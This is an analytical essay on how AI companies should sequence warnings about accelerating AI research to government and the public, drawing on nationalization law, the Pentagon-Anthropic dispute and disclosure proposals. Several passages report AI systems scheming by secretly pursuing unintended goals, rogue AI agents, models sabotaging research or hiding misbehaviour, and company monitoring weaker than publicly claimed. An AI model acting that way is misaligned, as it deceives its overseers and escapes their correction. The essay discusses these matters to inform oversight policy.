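A company that disobeys an order under the act can face criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a court for help. Rozenshtein also notes that a credible threat may be enough to change a company's behaviour. The powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and the extension in force in February 2026 ran through September.

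An equity stake makes the government a part-owner, with control that depends on the stake's terms as well as its size. Non-voting shares bring in money but give the government little power, while a single "golden share" can let it veto particular decisions, such as moving a headquarters. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the Trump administration already holds stakes of various kinds in about 20 private companies, including the chipmaker Intel.

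A full takeover gives the government control of the whole company. President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a law Congress had passed in 1916, and the government returned them in 1920. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, so taking over AI companies that investors may value at around a trillion dollars would be expensive.

### What *Youngstown* forbids

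The main legal obstacle to a sudden seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, hours before a planned strike, President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, and the defence secretary told the court in a sworn statement that stopping steel production would endanger them.

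The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three on 2 June. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither allowed this seizure. Congress had considered a similar power in 1947 and rejected it. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but the administration had found the procedure too slow. Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

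Judges still rely on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, weakest when Congress has forbidden it, and uncertain in between, when Congress has said nothing. Under this reasoning, an alarming briefing about AI research would not by itself give a president the right to seize a laboratory.

But *Youngstown* offers much less protection against measures that Congress has authorised in broad terms, such as export controls and purchasing rules. A president can use these to decide who may use a model or which suppliers the military avoids. The government will therefore probably find it far easier to restrict an AI company's products than to take its property. A frightening enough warning might also persuade Congress to pass a new law.

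### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The harshest public confrontation between the U.S. government and an AI company began over contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

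On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military and the second implied that it was essential.

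Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalised in early March. Hegseth also said that defence contractors could do no business with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department later described a narrower ban in court, under which contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

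Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and given it no proper chance to respond first. She found that the entire written justification was a four-page memo. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which would be strange if officials really feared sabotage.

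In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued, citing "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

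On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, says the military cannot plan properly if a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. The government that commands the army is also elected, unlike Anthropic's executives. But this is a better reason to choose another supplier than to punish the one that refused. Judge Lin made the same distinction and accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

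At a May hearing in the Washington case, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability could help justify calling a supplier a risk, and Judge Neomi Rao described the technology as "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). By that reasoning, officials could use a company's honest report that its models were getting harder to control as evidence against it. Lin was less receptive to this reasoning because the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

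### The proposals for government stakes

On 2 June, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to Americans, and have voting rights and board seats. Three days later, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said.

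Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that Sam Altman had privately suggested a government stake to administration officials well before Sanders spoke, and that OpenAI had published a proposal for a public wealth fund in April. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporate and government power.

In early July, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had floated giving the US government a 5% stake. Accounts of the report differ on whose shares he meant. *OpenAI Reportedly Wants All AI Companies To Give The US Government A Stake* (Moon, 2026) describes a contribution from every leading AI company, while *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (dpa-AFX, 2026) mentions only OpenAI's equity.

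On either reading, a 5% stake is far from a takeover. It would be worth $50 billion at a trillion-dollar valuation, but the other shareholders could easily outvote the government unless it had special voting rights. Sanders' 50% would give the public fund something close to control. Altman's offer might protect OpenAI, because a government that profits from a company has less reason to break it up or restrict it.

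### Did a warning cause any of this?

The Pentagon dispute was about what the military could do with a model it was already using, not how fast Anthropic's research was moving. The Mythos briefings cannot have caused it, because Hegseth announced the designation more than five weeks before Anthropic made Mythos public, and the argument over terms had begun the previous autumn.

The dispute does show that annoying the government in public is dangerous. Amodei had written and spoken openly about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company. An executive might reasonably infer that a private warning is safer than a public one.

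The proposals for equity stakes were mainly about money. Sanders wanted Americans to share the trillions of dollars that he expects AI to create, and Trump also spoke of a partnership. In the same week, Anthropic published its report on AI systems building their successors. The report could have made the companies look more powerful and therefore a better target, but it did not start the discussion, because Altman had already been making his pitch for months.

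Some evidence supports a weaker connection. Calls for nationalization returned after Anthropic warned that Mythos was too powerful for immediate release, according to Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). Those calls came from commentators responding to a public announcement, and a private briefing would not have reached them. The June export order is better evidence that warnings can lead to control, although it did not change Anthropic's ownership and followed a new finding from Amazon.

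The events of 2026 therefore suggest only that officials who are worried about a model may restrict who uses it. In none of them did a government take over a company because of a warning, private or public. That is only mildly reassuring, because there is also no clear public example of a company privately giving officials strong evidence that its research was accelerating out of control.

Securitization could also discourage early warnings. A company that has seen the government threaten a competitor with criminal penalties may tell officials less. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If executives agree, the designation may already have made early warnings less likely.

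### The case for a government project

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build advanced AI. He expected officials to react suddenly once they understood what was coming, much as they did when COVID-19 arrived. The project could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with a large defence contractor, or a joint venture between AI laboratories, cloud companies and the state, without formal nationalization.

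His argument is strongest on security and legitimacy. He thought that start-ups could not protect their secrets from determined foreign spies, and that no private executive should control a technology that could decide wars. A government already has a chain of command, courts and long experience with dangerous weapons. If an acceleration compressed years of progress into months, a single project could also pause for safety without the risk of an American competitor overtaking it.

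*Against Aschenbrenner* replies that such predictions help bring about the dangerous race they describe. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, also disputes that AI's move into national security is inevitable. Both are right that officials can choose how to respond. Still, any government would take an interest in a model that can break into banks and power stations, regardless of earlier predictions. By December 2026, the government had secret tests, an AI task force and some control over who received new models. The companies remained private, though Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true on time.

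In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders give a different reason for public ownership. They argue that the companies may never make steady profits, even though their products are useful. If the companies fail, Schneier and Sanders think the government should turn their research teams into national laboratories under Congress and run their data centres like water or electricity utilities. They say public laboratories could avoid advertising, share their results and stop duplicating each other's enormous training runs. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

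This plan is more democratic than a military project, and it would probably cost less, because the government would be buying failed companies. But it is triggered by a financial collapse, which a real acceleration would make less likely, because a company whose models were rapidly improving themselves would probably attract plenty of investors. The plan also relies on close oversight by Congress, whose members currently have too few technical staff to provide it.

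### The case against taking over a company

Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalization (outright government ownership) and "soft" nationalization through stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that competition between companies reveals which ideas work, whereas officials would have to guess and might favour the firms with the best political connections. He also sees a danger to free speech, an understandable concern when the product answers millions of people's questions. He prefers taxes or regulations that apply to everyone.

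Thierer's argument works best for ordinary products. It is less convincing for automated research inside a company, because competition may push developers to move faster than their safety work. A general rule could address that problem without public ownership, so his preferred remedy may still be sound even if his faith in competition is misplaced.

Hallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a leading AI company, raises a practical objection to nationalization in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* Hallard argues that much of a laboratory's value is knowledge in its researchers' heads. A government can seize chips and buildings, but it cannot force people to work long hours or stop them from resigning.

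Hallard imagines the government compelling Anthropic to remove safeguards from a model. The staff comply slowly, and a few important researchers leave. Their departures force a reorganisation, investors become nervous, and the company struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats, which brings more paperwork and security clearances. Customers then move to competitors' better models, leaving the government in control of a company that is no longer a leader.

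This is a thought experiment, and the first part of the real dispute went differently. Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion in May, three months after the designation, according to Lichtenberg. But the Pentagon had shut the company out of defence work, directly and through contractors, without trying to run it. Other evidence supports Hallard's point about staff. According to the Clearinghouse's court record, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so researchers at competing companies might also resist a takeover.

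Hallard recognises that automated research weakens this defence. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to seize, while one run by 15 executives and a large number of AI systems looks more like an ordinary defence contractor. A patient government could wait until the researchers mattered less. If it received an acceleration warning, it would know when that time was approaching and have a stronger motive to act. At Anthropic in August 2026, people still led about three-quarters of the research, so their departure would still have done great damage.

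### State control or company control?

Leaving everything with a company is also dangerous, because its executives answer mainly to a board and investors, and the public cannot vote them out. A government has elections, courts and a constitution, and can require a company to stop.

A government also has an army and a police force. Nationalization would add the most capable AI systems and remove the separation that lets a company refuse an illegal request. Anthropic could refuse to allow mass surveillance only because the Pentagon did not own the company. In the worst case, a few officials could use the systems to take power, a danger Davidson and colleagues describe.

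The form of control therefore matters as much as who holds it. A national laboratory that reports to Congress and publishes its safety results would be very different from a secret project under the defence secretary. But a president could turn the first into the second in an emergency, and much of the protection would depend on whether courts and legislators resisted. Powers to inspect a company, demand information and halt a dangerous training run carry less of this risk because they leave the research and the armed forces under separate control.

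Those limited powers work only if officials know what a company is doing, so staying silent is a poor way to avoid a takeover. The government could still learn of an acceleration from an employee, a competitor or an intelligence agency. If officials then found that executives had hidden the acceleration for months, they would have a much stronger argument for seizing the company than if executives had told them at the start.

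## What does the public gain and risk from hearing early?

Officials can know for months that AI research is speeding up while voters hear nothing. The public would live with most of the consequences, such as lost jobs, attacks on hospitals and AI systems that nobody can reliably control. People outside the United States would have even less influence, because they cannot vote for or against the officials who received the warning.

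The democratic argument for publication is that people should have a say in serious risks that others impose on them, which they can't have if they don't know about those risks. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument. In September it said that AI companies, including itself, should have to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

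Polls show support for caution about AI, but pollsters have rarely asked about this kind of disclosure. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Many of them would probably want to hear about an acceleration, but Gallup did not ask whether they would want to hear before officials had prepared a response.

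### The case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo forecast AI progress at OpenAI before he resigned, and now leads a small research nonprofit. He makes a detailed case for openness in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced a major new ability three to nine months after they first had it, and he expected them to wait longer once AI was automating their research.

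Company leaders would have reason to wait, because competitors might race harder, the public might panic, and the government might slow the company down or take it over. But Kokotajlo thinks even selfish executives would tell the White House, because a president who heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one already involved might treat the whistleblower as a traitor.

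This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to tell the government first and the public later, because telling the government could give officials a reason to prevent the public disclosure.

Kokotajlo also worries that a secret project would make mistakes, because a few dozen people under pressure to move quickly might have to decide whether the newest systems were trustworthy. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The figure is a guess, but outsiders often notice things that a small team has missed, and they have less to lose by saying so.

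If a company kept a speedup secret, employees might leak it, but automation would make leaks less likely. With a small group of researchers directing thousands of AI agents, fewer people could talk. The company could read everything the agents wrote and erase their memories. A whistleblower without documents might struggle to persuade anyone, because the public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI.

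Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe similar dangers in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research. They expect companies to keep some of their most capable systems for internal use, possibly for as long as those systems operate. Customers usually learn what AI can do by using it, and they could not do that with these systems.

The study focuses on two dangers. A "scheming" system, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, could help build its successors and gain resources without anyone noticing. A company could also gain enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions before outsiders understood what was happening.

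But Stix and colleagues recommend a much smaller audience than Kokotajlo does. Before using a highly advanced system internally, a company would describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards to selected staff and the relevant government agencies. Rules for dangerous microbes, new chemicals and pesticides already include such targeted disclosure. Disclosure would help detect scheming, because more experts would be looking for it. It would help less if the officials receiving the information wanted power for themselves.

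Many prominent researchers also want to give governments more information. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports on a September white paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned the public that "the window for action may close" once an intelligence explosion begins, and called for independent evaluators and more government visibility into automated research.

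Kokotajlo's own proposal also limits disclosure by keeping model weights secret, so that terrorists could not run the systems themselves. Once a company's models reached agreed test scores, it would publish its best internal results and its argument that the work was safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using internally.

### What publication could cost

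Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he feared it would intensify the race. He now thinks competitors will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out by spying. If he is right, secrecy mainly keeps the information from citizens.

This reply is more convincing for foreign governments than for rival companies, because American AI companies probably do not spy on one another as effectively as a foreign state does. A competitor could learn from detailed results which line of research to follow, and use them to persuade investors to fund it. A competitor with access to a model could also train its own model on that model's answers.

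Requiring every company to publish would be fairer than expecting one to publish alone, but it would still help the companies that were behind. Whether that makes AI more dangerous depends partly on what the leader would do with its advantage. If a company with a long lead would spend the extra time on safety, narrowing that lead would leave less time for that work. If it would race ahead regardless, the public loses little when competitors catch up.

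Kokotajlo's plan to admit 10,000 researchers is riskier than publishing a growth figure, because some of the researchers could misuse the models. Monitoring would catch some misuse, but it is hard to tell a safety researcher testing dangerous behaviour from someone who wants to cause it.

Publication might also lead to bad policy. Frightened voters could demand a ban on releasing powerful models, which would leave companies free to keep using them for research. Politicians could use the warning to argue for beating China. But officials can also act hastily in private. The Commerce Department took about a day to issue its June order against Anthropic, and public pressure had little to do with it.

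### Who knew about the Manhattan Project?

Kokotajlo compares secret AI development to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb in the Second World War. He argues that the project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and the history mostly supports him.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, which officials hid in broad categories of the army's budget. In June 1943, Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an investigation into wartime spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to drop the matter, and Truman agreed. Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after becoming president.

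Stimson and his colleagues told three House leaders about the project in February 1944 and four senators that June, mainly to secure more money. A few other members learned of it in 1945, but most of Congress voted for the spending without knowing its purpose. In March 1945, James Byrnes, a senior adviser, warned President Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed.

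Soviet intelligence had much better information. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, independently passed it secrets. In June 1945, a month before the first test, Fuchs gave his contact a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied that design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

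Secrecy still had some military value. Germany and Japan learned little about the project, and a published bomb design would have helped every country that wanted one. But secrecy also limited the project's own experts. In July 1945, 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless the surrender terms had been made public in detail and Japan had refused them. The petition did not reach him before the attacks, and the signatories could not take their case to the public.

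### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth's long account of the atomic bomb project. He explained the physics, the history of the work and the main ways of producing material for a bomb. He left out how to assemble a bomb and most of the chemistry and metallurgy.

Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens could carry out their responsibility for national policy "wisely only if they are informed". General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also wanted to publish because the report showed scientists which subjects they could now discuss and which they still had to keep secret.

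The commercial edition sold more than 100,000 copies. Scientists used their new freedom to oppose a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic research. In 1946, Congress instead passed a law that put the work under a civilian commission and cut off cooperation with Britain. The public therefore influenced who would control the technology, but it had no say in whether to build or use the bomb.

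The report also helped the Soviet Union by confirming which production methods had worked, and Soviet publishers quickly translated it. The first American version mentioned that an unexpected "poisoning" effect had almost stopped the reactors that made plutonium. The editors removed this detail from the commercial edition, but it appeared in the Russian translation. Its removal may even have shown Soviet readers that it was important.

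An AI company could similarly explain a danger without explaining how to reproduce it. But it would have to publish much earlier than Smyth did, because an account released after the main decisions would help people understand an acceleration while giving them little chance to influence it.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Anthropic's June report and a November post by OpenAI's chief scientist both shared internal company figures with the public but withheld most technical methods. Outsiders could question what Anthropic's figure of more than 80% AI-written code implied about productivity, but they could not count the code themselves.

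OpenAI gave the public more information when it published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki acknowledged that the record would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

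He proposed that companies set limits based partly on loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it was better at understanding and monitoring its models.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text gives the loss, also known as log-perplexity:

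loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and n is the number of tokens. A perfect predictor would score zero.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model scored about 0.76 and began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that the average probability the models gave the correct token (a geometric mean) rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, which is an average probability of about 50%.

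In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR staff Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used the record to calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The drop from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the new rate.

Other outsiders soon suggested explanations. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems around March. On this account, the gains from two years of ordinary human research arrived at once, followed by larger training runs. Much of the sudden drop would then reflect one company's recovery, and AI need not have caused it.

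The measurement may also be part of the explanation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted using a small amount of test data. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. If it did not correct for this, the scores of its older and newer models are not strictly comparable.

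Nobody outside OpenAI can settle these questions yet, because the test text came from the company's private code and other researchers cannot repeat the measurement. Raschka would also like to see loss plotted against the computing power used for training, which would help distinguish better methods from larger training runs. Even so, the public had a serious alternative to the most alarming interpretation within days. That would have been unlikely if only the White House had received the data.

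### Falling loss and rising capability

A headline that loss is falling seven times faster could easily mislead readers into thinking that AI is improving seven times faster. Loss measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training teach it to solve problems. One of those stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds.

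In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz similarly finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Anyone tracking only loss during those years would have missed most of OpenAI's progress.

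Loss can also fall quickly without an equal jump in test scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indices do not show the break visible in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs to work through a problem.

These differences affect Pachocki's proposed limits. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a limit on loss could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially once companies had a stronger reason to improve everything other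 than loss.

Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's contribution but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A company restricted only on loss would have reason to rely more on that later stage, which has its own safety problems.

In this case, publication led a competitor to publish comparable evidence and criticise the proposed safety measure. Supporters of openness would hope for this response, though it does not rule out a private decision to race harder. Published trends could also help people check promises to slow down. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that if companies were really pacing themselves, their progress towards automated research would visibly slow.

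### What outsiders can learn from a redacted report

Anthropic allowed METR to publish less about its own acceleration, but outsiders still found ways to test the conclusion. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter redrew METR's chart and found that the scores also fitted quite well with a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, another commenter compared companies' public scores and found that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic might therefore have been getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, with less help from AI researchers than METR believed. METR had private evidence that might answer this but could not show most of it. METR said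 that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Small choices of wording matter more when readers cannot see the data. Anthropic's public claim of a speed-up below two was consistent with its central estimate. But Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

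METR's October review found a larger difference between what the public and private evidence implied. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read Anthropic's internal August report, which argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. Their best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

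The internal report included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A citizen who read only the public report would therefore have had too much confidence in one of the main protections against a dangerous model.

Outside review can correct this kind of mistake, but companies still control much of the access. Kokotajlo complained to the senators that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents involving groups of rogue AI agents, and had given it just six days on the premises. Anthropic could remove any passage from the October review or veto its publication. It did neither, so the public learned that the withheld examples pointed towards weaker monitoring. A less willing company could have blocked that finding and left readers with the more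 reassuring version.

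## In what order should the audiences be told?

A company or official that wants to warn that AI development is speeding up can tell the executive branch first, tell several branches of government at once, tell the public first, or tell everyone at about the same time but in different amounts of detail. Something close to each of these happened in 2026.

### Four ways to order the audiences

In the latest example of telling the executive first, AI companies told the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies announced this on 2 December and saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). But the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. It warned that adversaries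 are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic said they would upgrade their security by 2027, several years earlier than planned, while restricting access to the research (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Google, Amazon and Apple also backed the US government's call to upgrade encryption systems (Chan, 2026, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*).

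Telling officials first helped in this case, because they could prepare advice before the news came out, and the public learned of the danger without learning how to exploit it. But Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the NSA also told AI companies to stop using AI for this research and was considering tighter restrictions. That may be wise, but outsiders cannot judge it without seeing the discoveries. The agencies also needed the public's help, because thousands of organisations have to replace their encryption. An acceleration warning would not require similar work from the public, so officials would have less reason to announce it.

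Telling several branches of government at once makes it harder for one office to suppress a warning. OpenAI came close to this in April, when it briefed the White House and several congressional committees on its new cyber model in the same week. But this also means more people learn the secret, and some are political opponents who may use it against each other.

Anthropic told the public first with its June report on AI systems building their successors, so nobody could suppress the figures. But a company that must publish everything it finds may try less hard to find problems, a risk that Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) raise in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. Telling the public first is also dangerous when it reveals a weakness that attackers could use before anyone fixes it.

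Anthropic's August risk report used the remaining design, with a short version for the public and a fuller one for METR. The short version was misleading, so when a report has two versions, an outside reviewer who has read both should say publicly whether the short one gives a fair picture.

### What current proposals recommend

IFP favours publication by default. It wants AI companies to publish information about general AI capabilities, the abilities needed for AI research, how far each company has automated its own research, how it manages the risks, and how it intends its models to behave. The exception is for some particularly sensitive facts, such as a breakthrough that foreign companies lack, which companies would share only with the US government. IFP thinks the leading American and Chinese companies already understand most of the general technical measures, so publishing them would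 do little to help competitors.

But IFP does not want the law to require companies to publish their research measures. It would reserve legal duties for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how models should behave. A company could therefore publish its growth figures while they made it look good and stop once they became frightening.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a public report with little sensitive detail and a fuller private one for auditors and regulators. Some facts, such as whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, would go to regulators first and to the public after a short delay. A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use of AI changed significantly. It would share figures only in confidence if they might make competitors race, such as those showing a sudden shift of computing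 power towards internal research.

They concede that outsiders may struggle to verify any of this without access to the models. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. That is less reassuring during an acceleration, when the exposure might come after the important decisions have been made.

In their September paper, Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and outside auditors. The reports would help officials judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely or has begun, and how well people are overseeing the AI systems that do the research. Governments could also require an outside body to test models before a company uses them internally. But Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow every company except its favourite. Sending the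 same reports to independent auditors would make such favouritism easier to spot.

Other proposals also give officials more information than the public. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), recommends a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Information about threats posed by the company's own staff would go mainly to regulators. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that companies tell the US government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

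Deciding what to withhold is easier with a list of specific measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 and rates how sensitive each one is. Staff surveys and scores on standard tests rate low. Gains in computing efficiency rate low to moderate, and lower when averaged across the industry. How much AI influences a company's biggest decisions rates high, because it reveals strategy.

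Incidents in which AI systems sabotage research or hide misbehaviour rate as moderately to highly sensitive, because disclosing them could reveal weaknesses that someone might exploit and could damage confidence in the company's products. Only the risk of exploitation is a good reason to keep them from the public, since a customer would want to know about sabotage that undermines confidence in the product.

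These proposals are mainly for routine reporting. They are a good guide to what each audience should receive, but an urgent warning also needs dates.

### What a delay costs

A simple calculation shows why the dates matter. Let s be how many times faster AI is progressing than before, and W the number of days an audience waits to hear about it. Then

progress during the wait = s × W days at the old pace

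Suppose a company spends 30 days checking its evidence before telling the White House. Congress hears 30 days after that, and the public 60 days after Congress. If AI is progressing three times as fast as before, then in the 120 days before the public hears, it makes as much progress as it used to make in 360. If the company instead tells all three audiences after the first 30 days, the public hears after only 90 days' worth of progress at the old pace.

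| Speed-up (s) | Public hears after 120 days | Everyone hears after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no speed-up) | 120 old-pace days | 30 old-pace days |
| 2 | 240 | 60 |
| 3 | 360 | 90 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 300 |

The calculation is only illustrative. It assumes a constant speed-up, which is unlikely if AI is improving itself. If progress began at three times the old pace and that pace doubled every 60 days, the 120-day wait would cover about 780 days of progress at the old pace, instead of 360.

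It also treats waiting only as a loss, but officials might use a month to protect a laboratory from spies, or discover that the warning was wrong. And a month of progress in designing viruses might be more dangerous than a year of progress in mathematics.

Institutions do not speed up just because AI does. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of the past century happening ten times faster. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. They also imagine technology advancing at its usual rate while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

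A committee that needs a month to arrange a hearing will still need about a month when AI development speeds up. A company can do little about that, but it can avoid making the committee wait another month for its turn to be told.

### How likely is a leak?

The usual reason for telling people one group at a time is to prevent leaks. If each of n people has a 1% chance of leaking, and each decides independently, then

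chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

For the Gang of Eight, the chance is about 8%. For 100 people it is 63%, and it passes 50% at 69 people.

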